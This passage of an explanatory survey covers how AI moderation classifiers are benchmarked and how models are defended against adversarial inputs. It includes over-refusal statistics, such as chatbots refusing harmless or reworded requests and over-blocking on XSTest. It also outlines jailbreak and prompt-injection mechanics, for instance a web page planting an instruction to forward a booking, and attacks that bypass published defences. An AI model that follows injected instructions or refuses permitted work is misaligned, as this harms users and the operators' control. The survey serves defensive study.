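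OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these two models with Safety Reasoner, the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking, and the two gpt-oss models OpenAI made them from. ToxicChat is a benchmark of real messages to an open-source chatbot.

| Model | Correct under all policies at once | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 set | F1 on ToxicChat |
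|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

For the first column, OpenAI gave the model several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if the label was right under every one. This is a harsh test, because a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, independently, would get all five right only $0.86^5$, or 47%, of the time. Converting the 46.3% into an accuracy per policy would require the number of policies, which OpenAI does not give. The moderation training helped most on this test, where the larger model gained about 14 points over gpt-oss-120b, compared with less than three on each of the other two.

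On familiar kinds of harm, a much smaller guard model may do as well. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 82.8 on ToxicChat in loose mode, though this was the better of its two modes and the two developers used different instructions. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worth the effort for more complex risks. A model that reads the policy is most useful when a rule is new or labelled examples are scarce.

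The reasoning is useful for finding out why a reply was flagged, but OpenAI warns that it may contain invented material that does not reflect the policy.

Rules that interact are a bigger problem. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations, each with a policy, and asked which rules the chatbot had broken. With about 16 independent rules per policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b named exactly the right set 38.6% of the time. Adding exceptions and conditions brought the average to about 29 rules, and the figure fell to 2.0%. It rose to 42.3% when the model was asked about one rule at a time and given the relevant context for each. The model could often apply a single rule, but it usually failed when it had to apply about 29 interacting rules together. With the full policy, the score of OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 fell less, from 54.0% to 35.3%. Asking about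 every rule separately is a workable remedy, but it takes about 29 requests per conversation.

Even with single rules, GPT-5.5 made errors. It sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied as one the chatbot had endorsed. Perspective had made a similar error when it flagged sentences saying that someone was not stupid.

Reasoning about every message would be slow and expensive, so in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant texts and sends only those to Safety Reasoner. The small classifiers need high recall because Safety Reasoner never receives what they miss. If the first stage catches 98% of violations and the second catches 90% of those, the pair catches $0.98\times0.90$, or about 88%. Even with this filtering, safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing in some launches.

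Some newer classifiers accept a written policy but skip the reasoning. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters to which the operator puts a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. The score is

$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}},$$

where $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the raw values that the model computes for the two possible answers. It needs only one step of computation, and the operator can set a threshold on the result. To make the model attend to the exact wording of a policy, Mistral had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that they violated one policy but not a very similar one. NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter guard model offers both a fast label and an optional reasoning mode for custom policies, according to *Opir* (2026).

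### Checking a reply while the model writes it

Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. An operator who checks only finished replies must either hold back the whole reply until the classifier has judged it or let the user read it first.

Take a model that writes 50 tokens a second and a reply of 640 tokens. Holding the reply back exposes nothing, but the user waits almost 13 seconds, plus the time for the check. If the system instead checks and releases the text in chunks of 32 tokens, the first words appear after about two thirds of a second, plus a shorter check. The drawback is that an ordinary guard model has to reread the whole reply each time a chunk arrives. For $n$ chunks, it processes

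$$1+2+\dots+n=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

chunks in total, which is 210 for this reply instead of 20.

Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that processes each token once, as it arrives, instead of rereading the reply. It flags the reply after two consecutive tokens are labeled unsafe or controversial. Requiring two tokens prevents false alarms from a single mislabeled token. The streaming version scores about two points lower on average than the version for finished text, partly because it has to judge a reply before it is complete.

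Its developers also measured how quickly it detects problems. Annotators marked the sentence in which each of 813 replies first became unsafe or controversial, and the classifier raised its first flag within that sentence in about 86% of cases. The user may already have read the start of the sentence, unless the system holds back a few words. Detection was slower when the text included the model's informal reasoning before its answer. The classifier caught the problem within 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases, which could leave up to two and a half seconds of text visible at 50 tokens a second.

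Training a streaming classifier is harder because a label for the whole reply does not show where it went wrong. Qwen's team cut replies off at successive tokens and had several models continue them. They looked for the first point where at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text so far unsafe. *Kelp* (2025) describes a streaming classifier that needs only labels for whole replies. *PGuard* (2026) presents a streaming classifier that uses signals from inside the chatbot's model, so no second model has to process the text, and tests it by scoring the reply every ten tokens.

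*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a classifier to forecast whether the rest of a reply will be harmful. This could stop a reply before the harmful words appear, but when the classifier wrongly predicts harm, it cuts off a reply that would have been fine.

OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner alongside a conversation, so the user doesn't have to wait and the system can still intervene if it finds a violation. A late intervention helps more with some harms than others. Removing an insult after three seconds still spares the user from looking at it, but someone who wanted dangerous instructions may already have copied them.

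### Images

A system can check a finished image before releasing it, or check it during generation. OpenAI checks outputs during generation for its image generator and for Sora 2, which makes videos. Safety Reasoner evaluates the output step by step and blocks unsafe results in real time.

Classifiers for images work much like those for text. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) describes a later OpenAI moderation model, omni-moderation, that scores images and text for the same categories of harm. Shieldstral takes an image and a question about it, such as whether it is safe to show to a minor. Mistral found that training data for this was scarce, because a language model can write unsafe sentences on demand but cannot supply unsafe pictures the same way. It filled the gap partly with ordinary photographs as examples of safe content. Shieldstral can also judge an image together with its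 text, so it may catch a harmless photograph with a threatening caption.

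## How is a moderation classifier evaluated?

The standard way to test a moderation classifier is to run it on labeled examples and count how often its decisions match the labels. Besides false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), evaluators count true positives (TP), which are violations the classifier flags, and true negatives (TN), which are acceptable items it lets through.

### Precision, recall and F1

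Three common scores come from these counts:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which lies closer to the lower of the two. A classifier with a precision of 100% and a recall of 10% has an F1 of 18%, compared with an ordinary average of 55%. None of these three scores counts true negatives, whereas accuracy, the share of all items that the classifier gets right, does. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that when violations are rare, accuracy can therefore stay high even if the classifier misses many of them.

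All of these measures depend on the threshold. Suppose a classifier gives five replies scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and the first, second and fourth are violations. With a threshold of 0.8, it flags two replies, both correctly, so precision is 100% and recall is 67%. With a threshold of 0.6, it flags all three violations and one harmless reply, so precision is 75% and recall is 100%. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every threshold. The area under it is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, so it doesn't depend on any one threshold. Random scores would give an area equal to the share of violations in the test set, which makes areas from different test sets hard to compare.

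Each of these numbers is an average over a fixed sample, so none of them guarantees a limit on what someone could get past the classifier by looking for its mistakes. Recall often drops on attacks that are new to the classifier.

An average across categories can also hide poor performance in one of them. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models against platforms' published rules. On Instagram's rules, the models' F1 scores averaged 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity.

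A single score also does not show which kind of error a model makes. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) combined about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful, and asked general-purpose models whether to flag each one. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both had poor accuracy, and an operator who looked only at accuracy would not know whether to expect a model to anger users by blocking harmless content or to let abuse through.

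### When violations are rare

Violations often make up about half of a test set, a share they almost never reach in real traffic. If 0.1% of a million replies break the policy, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 900 of the 1,000 violations but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable replies. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 8%. With the same recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%, it would wrongly flag about 500 replies, and its precision would be about 64%.

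| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 900 | 900 |
| Acceptable replies flagged | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Precision | 8% | 64% |
| F1 on this traffic | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| F1 on a test set that is half violations | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The last row is worrying because the two filters score almost the same on a balanced test set, although one would send reviewers about eight times as many flags as the other. Accuracy is an even worse measure, since the first filter would score about 99.0% and a filter that never flagged anything would score 99.9%.

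If $\pi$ is the share of violations, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its guard model had a precision of 99%, a recall of 97% and a false positive rate of 9% on a test of over-blocking. The formula shows that about 90% of the test items must have been violations. In traffic with one violation per thousand messages, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 1%. The real precision would probably be higher, since harmless items in such tests are harder to classify than ordinary messages, but the 99% figure is of very little use for estimating it.

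Low false positive rates are also hard to measure. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.05% would produce, on average, half a false positive on a test set of 1,000 harmless items. To estimate the rate with any confidence, the operator needs tens of thousands of harmless examples, which ordinary traffic supplies.

Which classifier is best depends on how common violations are and how much each kind of error costs. Hu puts this as

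$$\text{cost}=(1-\pi)F+\pi\lambda(1-R),$$

where $\lambda$ is how many false alarms one miss is worth. When violations made up half the traffic and both errors cost the same, Qwen2.5-32B was the best of the six open models that Hu compared. When they made up 5% or less, OLMo-2-7B was the cheapest, despite missing more than half of them, because it raised the fewest false alarms. An operator who thinks a missed threat is a hundred times worse than a false alarm would choose differently.

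The same reasoning applies within a policy. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a chatbot's failure rate in each category of harm by how often that category comes up in real conversations. A 1% failure rate on requests that make up 2% of traffic produces 200 bad replies per million conversations, while a 10% failure rate on requests that make up 0.01% of traffic produces ten. Those ten may still matter more if they are dangerous enough, so frequency can't be the only weight.

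### Where the correct answers come from

All of these scores depend on the labels being right. The labels, or ground truth, come from crowd-workers, trained annotators or other language models. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a widely used collection of conversations, three language models labeled the replies by majority vote. *Aegis2.0* selected these models partly by how well their labels matched those of the guard model WildGuard. A high score on those replies therefore partly measures agreement with WildGuard.

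People disagree even when they apply the same written policy. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators judged replies from nine test sets against MLCommons' safety policy. They were unanimous on 87.7% of items on average, ranging from 64% to 100% across test sets.

Raw agreement can flatter annotators when most items deserve the same label, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

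Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the audit *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two annotators agreed on 85% of sentences, but kappa was only 0.46 because they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Automated judges agree only moderately by this measure. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three of them in pairs and found kappas between 0.47 and 0.66.

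The hardest items are those near the edge of a rule. *BabelSafe* (2026) showed each item, with the rule it might break, to ten people. Individual answers matched the dataset's labels 88.1% of the time for simple requests but 72.6% for replies, which were deliberately written to be borderline. A classifier that matched 90% of the reply labels would agree with them more often than a typical person does. That score can't distinguish a classifier that applies the rule better than people do from one that has learned the tendencies of the language model that wrote the labels.

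*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement among annotators. Some annotators misunderstand the task, for example by judging the whole exchange when they should judge only the reply. Sometimes the policy is unclear. A ban on "offensive language", for example, doesn't settle whether a history lesson may quote some. Annotators may also understand the policy but have different views about what is harmful. Better training helps with the first cause and better wording with the second. A majority vote produces a single label in all three cases, but in the third that label leaves out the minority's view.

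Labelling errors distort an evaluation most when violations are rare. Suppose people label the million replies from the earlier example and mislabel one in a thousand acceptable replies as a violation. That adds 999 false violations to the 1,000 real ones. The filter with a 1% false positive rate flags 900 of the real violations but only about ten of the false ones, so its measured recall is 910 out of 1,999, or 46%, when its real recall is 90%.

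Developers sometimes recheck the labels that their classifier failed to match. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware on its own guard model, concludes that most of the model's apparent misses were errors in the benchmarks. That is plausible, but reviewing only the failures can only raise the classifier's score, because it leaves out the items that the classifier and the label both got wrong.

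Labels written by language models can push scores up too, because a mistake made by both the labelling model and the model being tested counts as correct. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of a subjective labelling task unrelated to safety, the same Llama answers had an average F1 of 0.44 when scored against human labels and 0.62 when scored against GPT-4's labels.

### Safe text that looks unsafe

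Tests for over-blocking use harmless items that a crude classifier would flag. The best known is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Many of the safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, use an alarming word in an innocent sense. The guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts.

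Another test, NotInject, uses harmless prompts containing words that often appear in prompt injections. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.5%. The samples are small, so that 3.5% was only four prompts.

Testing a chatbot rather than a filter also requires deciding what counts as a refusal, because a reply may answer part of the question and decline the rest. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses two over-blocking tests that score such replies in opposite ways. On XSTest, a partial refusal of a harmless prompt counts as an error, while on FalseReject, a safe partial answer counts as a success. A cautious chatbot that gives partial answers could therefore score badly on XSTest and well on FalseReject.

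A low over-blocking rate means little without the recall, since a filter that flags nothing would score 0%. The number of safe prompts used to calculate the rate also matters. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that its model refused 0% of XSTest's safe prompts and complied with 41% of the unsafe ones. However, its overall accuracy and refusal rate match those figures only if one of the 450 prompts was counted as safe and 449 as unsafe. So the 0% appears to come from a single prompt, and many of the "unsafe" prompts that the model answered were probably safe.

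A model can mostly over-block on one test and mostly under-block on another. *TRACE* compared 18 guard models and found that Google's ShieldGemma models wrongly flagged safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. Hu found the reverse for one of them, which missed 50% of harmful items and raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model. On NotInject, ShieldGemma had no false positives. The tests cover different kinds of harm, and ShieldGemma's policy covers only four, so anyone who says that a model over-blocks needs to specify the texts and the policy.

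### Dialects and text about minorities

False positives are a bigger problem when they fall mostly on one group. Researchers first documented this pattern on social media. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that hate-speech classifiers were more likely to flag posts in African American English. Other early work found that classifiers treated words such as "woman" or "Muslim" as signs of abuse because those words often appeared in abusive training examples. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarizes later evidence that grammar and word choice can raise the chance of a flag even when the text doesn't mention race.

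Recent measurements of dialect bias in chatbots' safeguards are harder to find. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. The models were about 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for texts in African American Language than for the same content in mainstream English. Because reward models are not filters, this is at best indirect evidence of bias in safeguards.

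For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. In one test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, but only 200 of the 400 were toxic, so at least 185 of the flags were wrong. The services also tended to flag reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate speech, while missing hostility that used no obvious slur. Results varied widely with the test set. Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless items in one collection and 42.3% in another.

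A classifier might make more errors on one group because that group's test sentences are harder. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues also compared neutral sentences that were identical except for the name of the group, so any difference in score must come from the name. They concluded that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech.

Stranisci and colleagues ran three guard models on sentences from web pages. All three flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people, and women more often than men.

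| Share of sentences flagged | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

The rates are so high because the comparison includes only sentences already flagged by at least one older filter, of the kind that developers use to clean training data. They also include correct flags, so they are not false positive rates. Web pages may mention women in sexual contexts more often than men, and a guard model that flags sexual content would then flag more sentences about women even if the word "woman" itself had no effect. In a smaller sample, two annotators would have kept 91% of the sentences that the guard models flagged, which suggests that many of the flags were wrong. But the annotators were deciding whether to remove text from training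 data, and the sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed. The gaps between groups are consistent across three developers and hard to dismiss, but it is unclear how much of each gap is bias.

### Refusals across countries and languages

A user who gets no proper answer usually can't tell whether a filter blocked the reply or the model gave an evasive one. The largest comparison of what users actually receive is *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, which Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They collected 1,118 sensitive questions and statements about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and generally dangerous topics, and translated them to cover 13 languages. They put a selection to 15 models, connecting to the online ones through whichever of 12 countries each was available in, and received more than 700,000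 replies.

Lipphardt and colleagues call an outright refusal "hard moderation" and use "soft moderation" for evasive or partial answers, heavy disclaimers, changes of subject and false information. Language models identified refusals by majority vote. Two of those models and a classifier trained for the purpose identified soft moderation. The trained classifier found it in 54% of replies, compared with about 16% for each language model. Much of the gap comes from what is counted as soft moderation. When a user wrote that gay people were a burden on society and the chatbot disagreed, the researchers counted the reply as soft moderation, though many people would call it an answer. The study's rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how often any of them withholds something.

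The topic made the largest difference. Models moderated 70% of replies on generally dangerous topics and 53% on hate speech, but only 17% on politics and 13% on religion. Models also differed greatly. On sexual topics related to Germany, Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 54% of its replies and GPT-4.1 moderated 7%. On religion in China, the figures were 41% for DeepSeek's online service and under 2% for GPT-4o mini. Among languages, Zulu had the highest overall moderation rate at 34% and Portuguese the lowest at 22%. Zulu speakers mostly got more evasive answers, while German had the most outright refusals.

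The effect of location is less certain. Connections through Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33% against an average of 30%, but only three of the eight online models were available there. Those three included Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most restrictive model overall, but not GPT-4.1, the least restrictive, so the mix of models may explain some or all of the difference. Comparisons within one model avoid that problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50% of its replies on German politics when the connection came from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. The researchers did not repeat each query to average out chance variation, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

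The study had no ground truth for which questions a chatbot ought to answer, so these figures are not error rates. They also combine the model's own behaviour with that of any filter around it. Moderated replies came faster than others, with a median of 3.3 seconds against 6.0, and Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that a filter had stopped them early. But those replies were also less than half as long, and a model takes less time to write a short reply, so speed is weak evidence for a filter. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that a filter replaces a blocked reply with a fixed message, so someone who runs the system can count its blocks separately from the model's own refusals.

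For outsiders, the best clue to whether refusals come from a filter or from the model itself is a model they can also run themselves. The researchers ran several models on their own servers, without any company's filter, and these still refused and evaded, so training alone can produce both. DeepSeek V3 was the only model they tested both ways. Its online service gave evasive replies 26.8% of the time, compared with 23.2% for the local copy. The paper's abstract reverses this difference. Outright refusals were slightly rarer online, at 3.5% against 4%. If DeepSeek had an external filter that blocked whole replies, it added no refusals overall, and most of the caution was already in the model.

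## How is a model protected against adversarial inputs?

Protecting a model against adversarial inputs usually takes more than a moderation classifier, which an operator can put around a finished model without changing it. Developers retrain the model or limit what it can do once an attack gets through. The oldest methods come from image recognition, where researchers could specify exactly what an attacker could change.

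### Adversarial training

The formula for worst-case loss, with a maximum inside a minimum, also describes a training method. In each round, the developer first attacks the current model by searching for the allowed change to each training picture that raises the loss most (the inner maximum). The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures (the outer minimum). Each round needs a new attack because changes that fooled the model before the adjustment may not fool it afterward.

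For the inner step, Mądry and colleagues moved each picture a little at a time:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

$x^t$ is the picture after $t$ steps. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss, and $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only that direction. Each pixel's brightness then changes by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction. If a pixel's total change exceeds the limit, $\Pi$ brings it back to the limit. With a limit of 8 brightness levels and a step size of 2, a pixel that starts at 100 can reach 108 in four steps, and a fifth step in the same direction changes nothing.

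The method protects against the worst change only if the search finds it. To check whether it does, Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different changes, but all of them raised the loss by similar amounts. A similar attack would therefore probably not do much better, but a different kind of attack might. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), we can usually say only that a specific attack found no change that fools a classifier trained this way. By 2019, stronger attacks had broken many defences that once looked sound.

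### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues offer a proof instead. They take any classifier $f$ and build a smoothed classifier $g$ from it. To classify a picture, $g$ adds different random noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy, and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

$c$ ranges over the possible classes, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise, which comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently for each pixel value. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the picture smaller than the certified radius $R$ can alter the answer of $g$, where

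$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, its values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is $0.25\times2.56$, or about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, where each pixel ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A radius of 0.64 covers changing one pixel by up to 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each.

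The proof works because an attacker who shifts the picture also shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one. Even for the worst possible $f$, a shift of size 0.3 in this example can lower the probability of the top answer from 0.9 to no less than about 0.75, which is $\Phi(1.28-0.3/0.5)$. A shift of 0.64 can lower it to 0.5, and with a larger shift another answer could become the most probable.

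The proof makes no assumptions about $f$, so it applies to networks of any size. But nobody can compute $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates them from samples, which leaves a small chance, set by the operator, that the certificate is wrong. The noise also makes pictures harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly and provably still labels correctly after any change of the given size.

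| Size of change | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

### Why the guarantees stop at text

Smoothing adds small amounts of random noise to an input, which works for pixel values but not for words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) therefore proposes randomly removing parts of the text instead. An earlier method, SmoothLLM, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's replies.

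SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds, because attacks lose their effect gradually as more characters change. It proposes the weaker assumption that an attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ after $k$ changes, where $\varepsilon$ is now a small probability that researchers estimate from known attacks. This assumption is more realistic, but the estimate may not apply to a new attack. Some attacks consist of gibberish that stops working after a few typos, whereas the false claims of ownership that Cisco Talos found in criminals' chats would still be readable after the same changes.

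Even a perfect certificate of this kind would cover only prompts that differ from a given prompt by a few characters, but an attacker can reword the whole request.

Adversarial training has trouble with text too, because its inner step depends on a good search for attacks. Rando and colleagues explain that gradients help less with text because there is nothing halfway between two words. Harm also has no formula, so automated attacks often pursue a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The resulting prompts are typically gibberish, and human experts have found stronger attacks by hand. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that automated attacks often fall well short of complete success even against undefended models. If a defended model resists such an attack, the defence may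 have worked, or the search may have been too weak. Chatbot developers have had to rely on defences without guarantees.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training is the most familiar of these. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, then reinforce this behavior with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good replies. This changes what the model tends to write but usually doesn't remove the harmful information it has learned. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by an association of leading AI companies, lists refusal training among common practices and calls its reliability an open question.

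One weakness is that the model learns to judge the request, and a user can hide a request's purpose. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI report that the company's o3 model answered a technical question in full but refused a second question that asked for exactly the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

Developers can also collect jailbreaks that have worked and train the model to refuse them. This is adversarial training with a list in place of the inner search. If $K$ is the set of known attacks and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of all possible texts, then

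$$\max_{P\in K}L(\theta,P)\;\le\;\max_{P\in\mathcal{T}}L(\theta,P).$$

Training lowers the left side, but the right side, which is the worst an attacker could do, may stay as high as before. The model will often resist variations on the attacks in $K$ too, though nobody can predict how different an attack has to be to succeed.

### Changing the model's internal representations

Some defences change the model's internal representations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. Gradient search works poorly on words, but it works on these numbers because they can change by tiny amounts. In latent adversarial training, the developer searches for a small change to the numbers that would make the model comply with a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse despite it. Rando and colleagues describe this as "virtual" adversarial training, since nobody has to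 find a prompt that causes the change. Because the changes aren't tied to prompts, the search may miss some that real jailbreaks cause and include others that no text could cause.

Circuit breakers, introduced in 2024, target the model's internal state when it writes harmful text. The developer trains the model on both harmful and harmless text. On harmful text, training pushes the model's representations away from those of the original model, so that it produces nonsense or stops. On harmless text, training keeps the representations close to the original so that ordinary answers stay the same. If a visitor tricks the museum's chatbot into starting to write something forbidden, the circuit breaker should interrupt it partway through, whichever trick the visitor used.

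A circuit breaker resembles an output filter built into the model in that it has to recognize harmful content but not the attack that prompted it. It learns to do this from a limited set of examples, so an attacker can look for a prompt that leads to the same content through a different internal state. Rando and colleagues say that the original tests of some language-model defences overestimated their robustness. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences in 2025 and got past many of them more than 90% of the time.

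### Rewarding a safe answer

OpenAI's response to the weakness of refusal training was to grade the answer instead of the request. In safe-completion training, which it first used for GPT-5, one grader scores how well a reply complies with the content policy and another scores how helpful it is. The reward for reply $i$ is

$$r_i=h_i\cdot s_i,$$

where the helpfulness $h_i$ and the safety $s_i$ both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a visitor asks the museum's chatbot how thieves open display cases. A detailed set of instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 earns 0.1. An overview of why museums use alarms as well as locks might score 0.6 and 1, and earns 0.6. Because the scores multiply, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation, and a reply that is merely safe earns little.

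Before this stage, the model also learns from examples of full answers, general answers without practical detail, and refusals that suggest an alternative. The request still matters only when a user openly states a harmful aim, in which case the policy requires a refusal even if the information is general.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's traffic. GPT-5 gave safe replies more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, which may explain some of the gain. A fairer test compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Safe-completion training improved safety on ambiguous prompts and left it about the same on malicious ones, with a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Human reviewers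 rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They judged the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%.

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

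This is good evidence that the method helps with ambiguous requests, including disguised ones. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because the prompts came from ordinary traffic and nobody revised them to defeat the new model. The graders also score one reply at a time, so a user who combines several safe answers would still succeed. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, keeping the decision to refuse but steering the refusal towards explanations and alternatives.

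### Ranking instructions by source

Refusal and safe-completion training limit what a model may write, but a prompt injection can succeed without any forbidden text. Developers therefore also train models to rank instructions by their source. For a museum's chatbot, the museum's instructions come first, then the visitor's, then those in any web page it reads. If a hotel's web page contains an instruction to forward a booking, and the teacher using the chatbot never asked for that, the model should ignore that instruction.

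Simpler methods need no training. The operator can mark or encode outside text so that it stands out, or repeat the user's request after it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods generally rely on the model's learned behaviour and offer no hard guarantee. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in the data it reads, on newly written attacks. The attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time, the same rate as against the undefended model in the test.

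Ranking also gives little protection when a user lets an outside text decide what the assistant should do. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted tasks by how much the user had left open. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies the whole action, while "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" requires the assistant to follow instructions it finds in the list. When GPT-4o-mini, an older model, had no defence, a standard attack succeeded on 87.5% of the tasks that left the action open, compared with 64% and 43% for the two more specific kinds.

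### Detecting attacks

A detector checks incoming text for signs of an attack, and the system removes or blocks whatever the detector flags. Unlike a moderation filter, the detector may let through a plain request for forbidden content, because such a request may not show any sign of an attack.

Detectors can be inexpensive. Some are small classifiers, and *PromptArmor* (2025) uses a general language model. With GPT-3.5 as the detector, it missed 15.7% of injections and wrongly flagged 11.2% of clean texts. The attack success rate fell from 54.5% to 6.8%. That is lower than the 15.7% of injections it missed, presumably because the assistant would have ignored some of those anyway.

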